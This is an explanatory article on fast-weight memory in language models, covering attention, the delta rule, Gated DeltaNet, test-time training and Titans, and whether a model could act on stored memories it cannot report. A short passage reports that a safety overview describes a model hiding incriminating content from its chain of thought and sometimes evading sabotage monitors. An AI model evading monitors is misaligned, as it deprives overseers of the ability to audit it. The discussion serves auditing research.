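# Memory stored in fast weights: what a language model can and cannot report about it

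## Where a language model keeps its past

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next word, a program picks one and appends it, and the network runs again on the longer text. To do this well, the network has to use earlier information, such as a name from the first page of a document, an instruction from an hour ago, or a fact from its training text. Most current models store this information either in a list of vectors that grows as the model reads or in the model's permanent parameters. Another design, which dates back to the early 1990s and has recently been revived, stores what the model has just read by updating a set of parameters, called fast weights, while the model runs. This raises the question of whether a model could act on information in its fast weights and still be unable to say what that information is.

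### Weights and activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each of which contains a few layers and outputs a vector of the same length. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives the number of blocks as 12 to 96 or more. A final step converts the last block's output into probabilities for the next token.

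The numbers in these vectors are activations, and they depend on the input. If "Tuesday" is changed to "Thursday", the activations change from that token on. The layers multiply the activations by other numbers, called weights, which in an ordinary model stay the same for every input. There are far more weights than activations. In the original transformer, the vector for one token had 512 entries, while a block of that width has about 3.1 million weights, roughly a million for attention and two million for the feedforward part, which processes each token on its own.

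Weights get their values from training. Suppose the network receives "The meeting is on" and gives "Tuesday", the word that really came next, a probability of 2 percent. A loss function turns this into a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability, which here is about 3.9. Calculus then supplies a slope for each weight: how much the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. A gradient step moves every weight a short distance against its slope,

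w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Run the same words through again and "Tuesday" comes out slightly more likely. Training repeats this over an enormous amount of text, and afterwards developers normally freeze the result. Weights that only training can move are slow weights. Fast weights change while the model is in use, often at every token.

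### Attention and the key-value cache

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets the vector for one token use information from the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin point out that in the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the word "it" could mean the chicken (too tired) or the road (too wide), so a useful vector for "it" needs information from both words.

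An attention layer gets that material by a kind of soft lookup. It has three matrices of slow weights and multiplies the current token's vector xₜ by each of them:

qₜ = Wq xₜ,  kₜ = Wk xₜ,  vₜ = Wv xₜ

The first result is the query, which the layer uses to search the past. The second is the key, against which later tokens will match their own queries. The third, the value, is what the token contributes when a match succeeds. In the version that Vaswani and colleagues (2017) set out in *Attention Is All You Need*, the layer takes the dot product of the query with every key so far, which yields one score per token, and divides the scores by the square root of the key's length. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those shares:

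yₜ = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₜvₜ

Softmax exaggerates differences between scores. Scores of 4, 1 and 1 become shares of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the output is almost a copy of the first value. Many papers call these shares "attention weights", but they are activations, since they depend on the input. A layer runs several of these lookups, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

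In a model that reads from left to right, later tokens can't change an earlier token's key and value, so software stores them instead of recomputing them for each new token. This store is the key-value cache, and it grows by one key and one value per token in every head of every layer. A stack of 12 blocks at the original width of 512 would add 12 × 2 × 512 = 12,288 numbers for each token. The model also compares each new query with more keys than the last, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. For that reason, as Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, designers fix a maximum length, the context window, and the model loses whatever falls outside it.

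### One fact in three places

Someone types "The meeting is on Tuesday" to an assistant.

In an ordinary transformer, the sentence enters the context window as a handful of tokens, and the model caches a key and a value for each token at every layer. In the lowest layer, the entry for "Tuesday" reflects little beyond the word itself. In higher layers, attention has mixed in information from "meeting", so the entry can stand for the pairing. When the user later asks "When is the meeting?", the question's tokens produce queries, some of these score high against the keys at "Tuesday", and attention feeds the matching values into the answer. The fact remains available as long as the conversation stays open and the sentence stays inside the window. If the operator deletes the cache but keeps the text, the model can rebuild the cache by processing the text again, and a person can read the text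 too. Many assistants appear to remember things from one conversation to the next, and a common way of doing this is to save notes and paste them back into the window.

A layer with fast weights stores its past in a matrix instead of a list. It also computes a key, a value and a query from each token, but it uses the key and value to change the matrix and then discards them. The write rule can be as simple as adding their product to the matrix. In the basic form that Irie and Gershman describe, the matrix starts at zero and changes with every token but never grows. With the dimensions of one head in the original transformer, it would hold 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The cache for the same head gains 128 numbers per token, so it reaches that size after 32 tokens and keeps growing. "Tuesday" is now stored as a slight change across the whole matrix, on top of the changes made by every other token.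 To read the matrix, the layer multiplies it by a query. The result is close to the value for "Tuesday" if the query resembles the key used to write it and the other entries do not interfere too much.

A fact stored in fast weights can last until the text ends and the matrix is reset to zero, or longer if someone saves the fast-weight state and reloads it. It can also fade much sooner. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016), Ba, Hinton and colleagues multiplied their fast weights by 0.95 at each step, which leaves an entry with about 8 percent of its strength after 50 steps. Research on artificial neural networks had until recently worked almost entirely with two kinds of variable, activities that change quickly and weights that are learned slowly. They saw no good reason for this limit and introduced fast weights as a third kind that changes at an intermediate speed.

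One of their tests was a simplified version of the Tuesday case. A small recurrent network, a type that reads one symbol at a time, received strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", in which each letter is followed by a digit, and had to produce the digit that belonged to the last letter (here 9). With 20 recurrent units, the network with fast weights got 1.81 percent of the test strings wrong. An LSTM of the same size, a standard recurrent network that holds its short-term memory in activations, got 60.81 percent wrong. At 100 units both made no errors, so the fast weights helped when the network had few activations in which to store the pairs. The task was much simpler than ordinary language, but the network recovered pairs that had appeared only once, a moment earlier, and that its slow weights could not have contained.

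The third place is the slow weights. In fine-tuning, a developer takes the finished model, runs further gradient steps on the sentence or on many texts that contain the fact, and saves the new weights. Often the developer trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaves the rest unchanged. An adapter of this kind belongs with the slow weights because it also stays fixed while the model is in use. The change persists across conversations and users until someone trains the model again or goes back to the old copy. The model uses the altered weights to compute every token of every text, even text unrelated to meetings, without a query to look up the fact. The input determines how much difference the weights make. The word "Tuesday" need not appear in the window, and the weights need not contain any record of when the fact was added or who supplied it.

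Real systems keep the past in more than one of these places. To save memory, designers often replace most attention layers with layers whose state has a fixed size, and keep a few ordinary ones. Monea, Ramji and colleagues (2026) use one such hybrid in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers*. One layer in five uses full attention, and the others use Gated DeltaNet, a form of fast-weight memory. Such a model stores the sentence about the meeting in both the cache and the fast weights. A correct answer doesn't show which of them supplied it, so anyone testing the fast weights has to remove the sentence's entries from the cache first.

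A looped model runs the same layers several times over one token before it moves on to the next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way, according to a report that Hashim (2026) discusses in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* Each pass normally writes its own keys and values, as Monea and colleagues note, so looping can enlarge the cache. But the repetition runs over the depth of the network and adds no new kind of store that carries the past from token to token.

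### Acting on a memory and reporting it

Suppose the sentence is no longer in the window or the cache, but the model still behaves as if it had the information. When the user asks for an hour for a phone call, the model suggests Monday, then Wednesday, and keeps skipping Tuesday. Then the user asks whether it knows of any meeting that week, and it says no. Can a memory change what a model does without the model being able to report it?

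A language model might use a fact stored in its fast weights yet fail to report it. This would be odd, though not impossible, if the fact were in the context window, where the model could quote it. The possibility is worth taking seriously with fast weights because the matrix's output depends on the query. A request to schedule a call may well produce queries close to the key for a stored meeting, while a broad question about what the model remembers may produce none close to it. The stored change would then affect the schedule but not the report.

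But the same slow weights compute the queries in both cases, and training could teach them to produce the right queries for questions about memory. One network also produces both the schedule and the report through the same upper layers, so content that reaches one has at least a path to the other. The architecture permits either outcome, and experiments are needed to determine which one occurs in a given model.

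Such experiments examine self-reports, which are a model's statements about its own states, memories or dispositions. A self-report is informative only if it depends on the stored content and goes beyond what an outsider could guess. Few experiments have tested fast weights directly. Most of the related evidence comes from models with fine-tuned slow weights, from work on activations, or from people with and without brain damage, and applying any of these results to fast weights requires further argument.

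Where a model keeps information matters in practice to anyone trying to find out what it has picked up. If the information is text, people can read it. Developers already do this with the chain of thought, the working notes that many current models write before they answer. Hashim recalls that OpenAI credited reading such notes with helping it catch misaligned behavior while training a new model. But the notes are becoming a weaker source. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and as sometimes able to evade the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. Those findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, but the company still concluded that auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought are needed.

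One way to find out what a model has stored is to ask it. This takes little effort and requires neither access to the weights nor special tools. It would be especially useful for fast weights, because every conversation leaves a different state behind and nobody could inspect them all by hand. But if fast weights can influence behavior without affecting what the model reports, a model could answer "I have no record of a meeting", with no intent to deceive, and still avoid scheduling anything on Tuesday because of that meeting.

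## Fast weights: a memory written as a matrix

Fast weights began as an idea about the brain. In *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg (1981) argued that the conventional theory could not express relations between active cells, such as several of them representing parts of the same object. He proposed that synapses, the connections between nerve cells, switch rapidly between conducting and non-conducting states, and that this switching is the basis of short-term memory. Long-term memory still depended on slower, more lasting change.

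Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave every connection in a neural network a slow weight and a fast weight, whose sum was the connection's effective strength. Both weights followed the same error gradient, but the fast weight changed more quickly and lost 1 percent of its size after every update. The network first learned 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings. It then learned five new pairs without rehearsing the old ones, and its recall of the old pairs got worse. When Hinton and Plaut retrained it on only ten of the original hundred, recall of the other ninety at first improved almost as much as recall of the ten. This happened because the network stored each pair across many connections, so rehearsing a few pairs pushed all the weights back toward their earlier values. Once the fast weights had decayed, the five new pairs would return. A change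 in weights can therefore affect far more than the items that caused it, so a list of the ten rehearsed pairs would have been a poor description of what these fast weights did.

Neither proposal gave a network a way to learn what to store, as Irie and Gershman point out. Schmidhuber's *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991) supplied one by using two networks. The first, S, learned slowly by gradient descent and output changes to the weights of the second, F, which gave the answers. In one experiment, run by the student Klaus Bergner, the system followed a car owner who drives around, parks in one of three slots and returns after a random length of time. S received a brief signal for the slot when he parked, along with random distracting signals. F had a single input, WHERE-IS-MY-CAR?, and one output for each slot. Within 6,000 time steps of training, S had learned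 to strengthen the connection between the question and the slot where the car stood, and the system reliably gave the right slot.

The car's position was now in F's weights, and no unit had to stay active to preserve it. Schmidhuber's 1992 paper *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* suggests that a single weight may do a job for which earlier designs needed a whole unit. F was also unusual because its only input was the question. The stored position could affect only the answer, so F used the memory only when reporting it. In a language model, by contrast, the same fast weights receive queries from every kind of text.

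Two more designs followed in 1993. In one, as Schmidhuber (2017) recalls in a set of slides, a recurrent network learned to control its own fast weights. This raised the number of values available for memory from the number of hidden units to its square, so a network with 100 hidden units could have up to 10,000 changeable weights. The other, *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*, gave every connection in a network an address. The network used some of its outputs to choose an address and received the weight at that address as an input, so it could look up its own weights one at a time and also change them. The fast-weight layers in current language models have no mechanism for looking up individual weights and can be read only through queries.

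Ba and colleagues, whose small network recalled letter-and-digit pairs from fast weights, returned to the idea in 2016 with a simpler write. They had no second network to decide what to store. At each step the vector of hidden activations, h, served as both key and value:

A ← 0.95 A + 0.5 h hᵀ

Here A is the matrix of fast weights. Ba and colleagues also argued from biology that rapid, temporary changes in synapses could hold working memory, which lasts from about a tenth of a second to minutes. That is long for neural activity to sustain by itself and short for the lasting changes in synapses that support long-term memory. They showed that reading from such a matrix is equivalent to a form of attention over past hidden states, a connection that later work extended to transformers.

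### The programmer and the matrix it writes

Irie and Gershman use the name fast weight programmer for any system in which one network, the slow net, generates changes to the weights of another, the fast net, from the inputs it receives. In a typical language model both are very small. The slow net consists of the matrices that produce the key k, the value v and the query q, and the fast net is the single matrix W. In the basic version, the layer adds the product of value and key:

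W ← W + v kᵀ

The term v kᵀ is an outer product, a table with a row for each entry of v and a column for each entry of k, in which every cell holds the product of the two corresponding numbers. In the same notation, a read is

y = W q

The outer product lets two short vectors change a whole matrix. For a 64 by 64 matrix, the slow net has to produce 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Schmidhuber tried both options on a simple task in which F had to switch its output on at the first B after each A. The system learned the task within 300 time steps when S had one output for every fast weight, and took up to 800 with outer products. But with outer products, the number of outputs grew with the number of units in F rather than the number of weights. Irie and Gershman consider the outer product more practical than the alternatives because it needs fewer outputs.

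A read after a single write gives (v kᵀ) q, which equals v multiplied by the dot product of k and q. If k has length one and the query equals k, the dot product is 1 and the layer returns v exactly. If the query is at right angles to the key, the result is zero. After many writes, the layer returns the sum of the stored values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key and the query.

The model learns its keys and values in training, without anyone specifying what they should be. When it makes a wrong prediction late in a text, backpropagation carries gradients through the read and the earlier writes to the slow weights that produced them. Gradient steps then adjust those slow weights so that the next text produces a more useful matrix. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, call the resulting keys and values "self-invented"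 patterns. A key that the layer writes for "meeting" therefore need not correspond to any word or concept that a person would recognize, and someone who inspects the matrix has no reference for what its patterns mean.

### Two writes into a two-by-two matrix

Suppose a layer stores the value v₁ = (2, 1) under the key k₁ = (1, 0). The matrix becomes [[2, 0], [1, 0]], where each inner bracket is a row, and reading with k₁ returns (2, 1). The next token has the value v₂ = (0, 3) and the key k₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their outer product is [[0, 0], [1.8, 2.4]], and addition gives

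W = [[2, 0], [2.8, 2.4]]

Reading with k₁ now returns (2, 2.8) instead of (2, 1). Both keys have length one, but they overlap, with a dot product of 0.6, so the result includes 0.6 times the new value, v₂. Similarly, reading with k₂ returns (1.2, 3.6), which is v₂ plus 0.6 times v₁. This is called interference, and it occurs whenever a query overlaps with more than one stored key.

The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, begins with a read. The layer looks up what the memory already returns for the new key and writes only the difference between that and the wanted value:

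W ← W + b (v − W k) kᵀ

The number b sets the strength of the write. With b = 1, the first write is the same as before, because an empty matrix returns zero. Before the second write, reading with k₂ returns (1.2, 0.6), all of it left over from v₁. The difference from the wanted value is (0, 3) − (1.2, 0.6) = (−1.2, 2.4). The layer multiplies this by k₂ and adds the result:

W = [[1.28, −0.96], [2.44, 1.92]]

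Reading with k₂, the newest entry's key, now returns exactly the correct value, (0, 3). Reading with k₁ returns (1.28, 2.44), so the older entry is still wrong. Both of its numbers are wrong under the delta rule, whereas only the second was wrong under addition.

The matrix is large enough for both pairs. [[2, −1.5], [1, 3]] returns (2, 1) for k₁ and (0, 3) for k₂. If the layer could keep alternating between writing the two pairs, the delta rule would approach this matrix, and each write would reduce the error to 0.6 of its previous size. But a layer that reads a text once makes one write per token. Ba and colleagues noted that repeated error correction uses weights much more efficiently, but they chose a single-step rule for its simplicity.

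The delta rule helps most when a key recurs with a new value, as when a text says that a meeting has moved to another day. Suppose the layer has stored (2, 1) under k₁ and the text then pairs k₁ with (0, 3). With simple addition, k₁ retrieves (2, 4), the sum of the two values, which matches neither. The delta rule with b = 1 replaces the old value, so k₁ retrieves (0, 3). With b = 0.5, k₁ retrieves (1, 2), halfway between the old and new values.

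The rules also differ when the text repeats a pair. Addition doubles the stored value. Under the delta rule, the layer writes nothing because the difference between the new value and the stored one is zero, so the matrix doesn't record how often the pair appeared. A model might then give the correct day of the meeting but be unable to tell from that matrix whether the user mentioned it once or five times.

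### Why Schlag and colleagues gave up addition

With the additive rule, keys must be at right angles to one another to avoid interference altogether, and a space of d dimensions has room for only d such directions. Schlag and colleagues tested this limit with keys of 64 numbers. Their models read between 20 and 600 random key-value pairs and received one of the keys as a query only at the end, so they had to store every pair. The additive memory began to make errors at about 60 pairs. The limit rose when a fixed function first expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 numbers, though this also made the matrix larger. Ordinary softmax attention, which keeps every key separately, did better than all the additive memories but had some trouble above 500 pairs.

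Most texts have far more than 64 tokens. Schlag and colleagues reasoned that a memory without room for every association has to select which ones to keep, and addition cannot drop any. To isolate this problem, they ran a second test with 20 keys and 40 writes, so many keys received a new value during the test and the right answer was always the latest one. Addition failed here too, although the matrix had room for all 20 keys. The delta rule did better than every other rule they tried. It lets the layer correct an outdated entry, though it does not increase the number of directions available in the matrix.

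The slow net also computes b for each token, so it can learn to write important tokens strongly and filler words weakly. Schlag and colleagues kept b between 0 and 1. Irie and Gershman describe newer versions that let b go up to 2. Values above 1 overshoot the target value, but allowing them extends the range of computations the layer can perform.

Schlag and colleagues then trained small language models on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 35 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 35 equally likely words. Their smallest models processed 256 words at a time with keys of 16 numbers per head, so the memory was far beyond its limit. The test perplexity was 38.3 with the additive rule, 35.5 with the delta rule, and 34.1 for an ordinary transformer of about the same size.

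The gap became much wider when they carried the matrix over from one stretch of text to the next instead of clearing it. In this test, on somewhat larger models, the additive memory broke down, with a perplexity above 260, while the delta rule reached 29.4. A Transformer-XL, which carries over activations from earlier text, scored 65.5 with a store the same size as the matrix and 25.5 with one about 48 times larger. The delta rule thus did better than stored activations in the same amount of space, but worse than a much larger store of them.

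### Gates that forget

The delta rule removes old content only where the new key overlaps with it. If a conversation turns from meetings to cooking, the remains of the meetings stay in the matrix until some later key happens to touch them. A forgetting gate clears them in a different way. Before each write, the layer multiplies the entire matrix by a number a between 0 and 1, which the slow net computes from the current token. Mamba2, a layer of this family from 2024, combines such a gate with additive writes. *Gated Delta Networks* (2024) introduced Gated DeltaNet, which combines it with the delta rule:

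W′ = a W

W ← W′ + b (v − W′ k) kᵀ

The layer compares the wanted value with what the faded matrix returns, so the fading also changes the error that the write corrects, as *SWGDN* (2026) explains. In the example above, a gate of 0.5 before the second write would reduce the old value from (2, 1) to (1, 0.5). After the write, k₂ would still return exactly (0, 3), and k₁ would return (0.64, 2.12).

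*Gated Delta Networks* reports that the combination learned associations better than Mamba2, cleared its memory more flexibly than the delta rule alone, and gave better results across a range of tasks. Irie and Gershman accept the advantage for language but don't assume it holds elsewhere. In unpublished work, they found that forgetting made the model worse in some game environments.

Even a gate close to 1 erases much of the memory over time. At 0.99 per token, an entry that no later write changes falls to half its strength after about 69 tokens, and at 0.999 after about 690. Gated DeltaNet applies one gate value to a head's whole matrix, so a name that matters for the next hour fades as quickly as a passing remark.

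Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has a separate gate for each entry of the key and so for each column of the matrix. If the earlier matrix [[1.28, −0.96], [2.44, 1.92]] has a gate of 0.5 on its first column and 1 on its second, reading with (1, 0) returns half of what it did before, and reading with (0, 1) returns the same as before. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that if all the gates are equal, the rule is the same as Gated DeltaNet's. The strength b is still a single number, so the layer can't erase an old value strongly and write the new one weakly in the same step.

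With separate gates, what the matrix loses first depends on which columns store each piece of information, which training determines. In principle, a layer could retain the day of a meeting long after it had lost who mentioned it. The model would then have the fact but not its source, at least in that layer.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Most layers in some of the largest language models now use this kind of memory. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 as a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. The company's announcement, Kimi (2026), ranks it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently ahead of the other models in its tests. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that 69 of the 93 layers that process text use Kimi Delta Attention. The other 24 use attention over the entire preceding text.

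K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on November 4, 2026, keeps the 69 fast-weight layers and changes only the other 24. These now use sparse attention, in which a learned index selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. Raschka describes K3 as a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model from the year before. Raschka also lists Kimi Delta Attention as a component of another recent model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

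In these models, each sequence (one conversation or document) normally has its own fast-weight state. Two people using K3 at the same time share its slow weights, but each conversation has its own matrices. The design does not require a separate state for each sequence. Schmidhuber trained his networks on an unbroken stream of events with no marked beginnings or ends, and Schlag and colleagues carried the matrix over from one stretch of text to the next.

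Operators do save and reload the state in one common situation, when many requests open with the same text, such as a long set of instructions or the files of a software project. This avoids processing that text again for each request. With a key-value cache, software can keep the entries for the shared opening and delete the rest. It can't divide a fast-weight matrix this way, because every later token changes the same numbers, so it has to save a copy of the matrix where the shared opening ends. Kimi acknowledges that its design "poses new challenges" for this kind of caching. The company wrote new software to handle it, and reports that its service finds reusable material in the cache more than 90 percent of the time in coding work. The restored matrix holds only what the model would have stored by reading the shared opening again, so it contains nothing from other users' conversations.

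## Test-time training layers and Titans

The delta rule corrects an error, much as ordinary training does with a loss and a gradient step. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) built layers on this similarity in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*. The memory in each layer is a small model with its own weights, and the layer processes a text by training that model on it. They call this a test-time training (TTT) layer because the training continues while the full model is in use. When a write is a gradient step, the memory can be any network that gradient descent can train, not just a matrix.

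### The inner loop

The layer still computes a key k, a value v and a query q from each token. The small model, written f_W because its weights are W, receives the key and has to return the value. Its loss is the squared distance between what it returns and what it should return:

L(W) = ‖f_W(k) − v‖²

For each token, the layer takes a gradient step on this loss and then reads with the query:

W ← W − η ∇L(W)

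y = f_W(q)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight in W. The step needs no outside labels, since the key and the value both come from the token the layer has just read. Sun and colleagues call this series of steps the inner loop.

Suppose f is a single matrix, so that f_W(k) = W k. The gradient is then 2 (W k − v) kᵀ, and the step becomes

W ← W + 2η (v − W k) kᵀ

This is the delta rule with b = 2η. In the two-by-two example from the previous section, the matrix after the first write was [[2, 0], [1, 0]], which returns (1.2, 0.6) for the key (0.6, 0.8) instead of the wanted value (0, 3). The loss is 1.2² + 2.4² = 7.2 and the gradient is [[1.44, 1.92], [−2.88, −3.84]]. A step with η = 0.5 gives [[1.28, −0.96], [2.44, 1.92]], the same matrix that the delta rule produced.

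The layer takes the gradient at the current W, so each update depends on what the layer has already written. If it always took the gradient at a zero matrix instead, the error would be the full value v every time, and each update would add v kᵀ. Sun and colleagues identify this additive rule with linear attention.

Taking one step per token is slow on current chips because each step has to wait for the previous one. Sun and colleagues therefore process tokens in groups of 16 and compute all 16 gradients from the weights at the start of the group. A token's update can then correct what earlier groups wrote, but not what its own group wrote. If a text pairs k₁ with (2, 1) and later in the same group with (0, 3), an empty memory with η = 0.5 will retrieve (2, 4) for k₁ after the group. This is the sum of the two values, as under addition, and matches neither. Small groups keep such cases rare.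 In a model with 125 million parameters, going from one group of 2,048 tokens to groups of 16 lowered perplexity from 14.05 to 12.35, the largest gain from any single change Sun and colleagues tested.

There are two versions of f. TTT-Linear uses one matrix, but it also normalizes the output and adds the input back. It matches the delta rule exactly only without these additions and with one step per token. TTT-MLP uses a two-layer feedforward network whose hidden layer is four times as wide as its input. For keys of 64 numbers, TTT-MLP has 32,768 fast weights, compared with 4,096 for TTT-Linear.

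The second layer, with a nonlinear function between it and the first, also removes a constraint on what the memory can represent. A matrix has to return the sum of two values for the sum of their keys. But the second layer makes the effects of a write harder to trace. In a matrix, the dot product of two keys determines how much a write under one disturbs a read with the other, while in a two-layer network the disturbance also depends on everything else stored by then.

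Sun and colleagues checked that the inner loop learns. On texts of 2,048 tokens, the updated weights had a lower loss on the current token than the starting weights, and the gap widened as the text went on. They then trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and compared them with a transformer and with Mamba, another design with a fixed-size memory. With a context of 2,000 tokens, TTT-Linear performed about as well as either. With 32,000 tokens, predictions from both TTT models and the transformer kept improving with more context, while Mamba's stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens. TTT-MLP made better use of long texts than TTT-Linear for the same amount of arithmetic, but it ran slowly because the chip had to move a larger memory back and forth.

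### What the outer loop trains

The inner loop changes only W. The outer loop is ordinary training on next-token prediction, and it sets everything else: the matrices that produce keys, values and queries, the starting weights W₀, a vector that determines the learning rate for each token, and the rest of the network. The inner loop's training set is a single text, with each token as an example, and that text is one example in the large collection used to train the outer loop. Backpropagation has to pass through the inner loop's gradient steps, so the outer loop computes gradients of gradients.

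When a user mentions a meeting on Tuesday, only the inner loop stores it. The outer loop, which ended before the conversation began, produced keys, values and step sizes that tend to store such facts in a way that helps predict later words. Training has no separate term that rewards an accurate description of W, so it improves a model's answers to questions about its memory only to the extent that the training texts contain something similar, such as a passage that asks about or restates what came earlier.

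### Titans

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use the same loss but a more elaborate update. Their memory is a feedforward network with one or more layers, and each token changes it in two steps:

S ← m S − η ∇L(W)

W ← a W + S

The slow weights compute m, η and a afresh for each token.

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", by analogy with people, who remember unexpected events better. The gradient is large when the memory returns something far from the target value, so a repeated fact changes the memory very little, as under the delta rule. The term can mislead, because it refers to the error in one layer's prediction of one vector, which may have little to do with what a reader would find surprising. The layers above receive only what the memory returns for a query, not the size of the gradient, so a Titans model could store something because it was surprising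 and have no record that it was.

The term m S is momentum, a standard device in training, which Behrouz and colleagues describe as past surprise. They introduced it because the gradient can become very small after a few surprising tokens, and the memory might then miss important information that follows. Suppose a weak write stores 10 percent of a value in an empty matrix with no forgetting (a = 1). If m is 0.9 and the next ten tokens have keys at right angles to the first token's key, the stored share rises to 69 percent, although the first token never occurs again. Behrouz and colleagues say the memory also favors tokens close to surprising ones. In this example, however, momentum strengthens the surprising token's own entry and leaves its neighbors' entries as strong as they would have been without the surprising token. S is also part of the memory, because saving W without S would lose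 the writes still in progress.

The factor a is a forgetting gate like those in the previous section, and in training it would be called weight decay. If m = 0 and the memory is a single matrix, the update is essentially the Gated DeltaNet rule.

Titans models also have persistent tokens, which are learned vectors that the model places before every input. They stay fixed while the model is in use, so they belong with the slow weights. Behrouz and colleagues intend them to hold knowledge about how to do the task rather than about the current text.

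A Titans model can combine its memory with ordinary attention in three ways. In memory as a context, the model cuts the text into segments and uses each new segment as a set of queries to the memory. It puts the retrieved vectors and the persistent tokens in front of the segment, runs attention over all of them, and uses the output to update the memory. In memory as a gate, the model runs attention over a sliding window of recent tokens alongside the memory, then multiplies their outputs together after some rescaling. In memory as a layer, the text passes through the memory first and attention works on the result.

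These arrangements might differ in how easily a model could report what it has stored. With memory as a context, attention can select retrieved content as it selects words in the current segment, whereas with memory as a gate, retrieved content only modifies an existing signal. Behrouz and colleagues compared the three arrangements on prediction, reasoning and retrieval, but did not ask the models about their memory.

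The largest Titans models had 760 million parameters. On Wikipedia text, the memory without attention reached a perplexity of 20.0, compared with 21.2 for Gated DeltaNet, 24.2 for a TTT model and 25.2 for a transformer. Adding attention lowered it to 18.6 with the memory as a gate, 19.1 as a layer and 19.9 as a context, though memory as a context did best on long texts. Gated DeltaNet with attention also scored 19.9. In a separate test, removing either forgetting or momentum raised the memory's perplexity from 27.0 to about 29.0, and replacing its deeper network with a single matrix raised it to 28.5. Deeper memories predicted better but trained more slowly.

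### What a reimplementation could reproduce

Behrouz and colleagues published these results without their code. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, wrote their own version and found the original description incomplete. It did not specify whether predictions should come from every segment or only the last, how to return the output to the segment's length after adding the retrieved vectors, or whether the memory-as-context block could be stacked. The original paper also omitted the number of attention heads and layers, and it did not separate the effect of updating the memory during use from the effects of other components.

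Di Nepi and colleagues filled these gaps with explicit choices and tested small models on three tasks. Their version of Titans correctly filled in 5.5 percent of the hidden words in news articles, against 5.6 percent for a standard model with the same training budget and 5.2 percent for Titans without its memory. When the task was to predict the next film a person would watch, the memory raised a ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, just short of an established method's 0.45. On a standard set of temperature readings from electrical transformers, the memory alone did slightly better than two established methods, with a mean squared error of 0.487. Behrouz and colleagues had reported a lower error, 0.420, on the same dataset.

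The reimplementation thus supports the claim that the memory helps, but not the claim that Titans generally outperforms competing models. It provides very little evidence for or against the claims about long texts. Because their hardware was limited, Di Nepi and colleagues used sequences of 128 to 512 tokens, split into segments of typically 32 to 128, whereas the original paper describes contexts of more than two million tokens. Splitting such short texts caused most of the performance loss that the memory then partly reversed.

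In one experiment, Di Nepi and colleagues came closer to testing learning after release. They froze the rest of the network and let only the memory keep updating through its own loss. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more passes it slowly fell. They suggest that the frozen key and value matrices no longer fitted the memory as it changed. The memory still seems useful within a single text, where removing it had lowered the scores. But a memory that an outer loop has prepared for short-term use may not improve a model by continuing to update.

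### ATLAS, LaCT and Nested Learning

Titans still computes each new gradient on the current token alone. *ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a loss over the last c tokens, weighted by learned gates. This update, the Omega rule, becomes the delta rule when c = 1. Each token contributes to c updates in a row, so repeated updates can reduce the error in both of two overlapping entries, which a single pass of the delta rule can't do. ATLAS also uses Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of an update across directions, and increases capacity by expanding the keys with products of their components. Behrouz and colleagues prove that the number of independent pairs a matrix can store exactly is at most proportional to the key length, and that products of up to p components raise this limit to the order of the key length to the power p.

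Large-chunk test-time training (LaCT) makes far fewer updates. *Universal Test-Time Training* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that each layer's memory is a small feedforward network, which the layer reads throughout a chunk of text and updates once at the end. Cai and colleagues use chunks of 4,096 tokens in their own language models. Until that update, the memory contains nothing from the current chunk, so the model relies on attention over the last 4,096 tokens instead. A fact from the previous sentence is therefore usually available only through attention. Each layer has its own memory in the designs described so far, but the layers in Cai and colleagues' models share one, so a lower layer can read what a higher layer wrote in an earlier chunk.

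Nested Learning, a framework that Google researchers published in 2025, treats a model as a set of learning problems, one inside another, each with its own rate of change. Its demonstration model, Hope, combines a memory derived from Titans with a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different rates. The slower blocks are meant to retain information longer, so that the model has a range of memories between fast and slow weights.

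### Training the model's own layers on the text

All these memories learn to return values for keys, a task that the outer loop tunes to be helpful. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) drops this intermediate task. Its model, TTT-E2E, is a transformer whose attention covers only about the last 8,000 tokens. While it reads, it trains some of its feedforward layers to predict the next token, with the same loss used in ordinary training.

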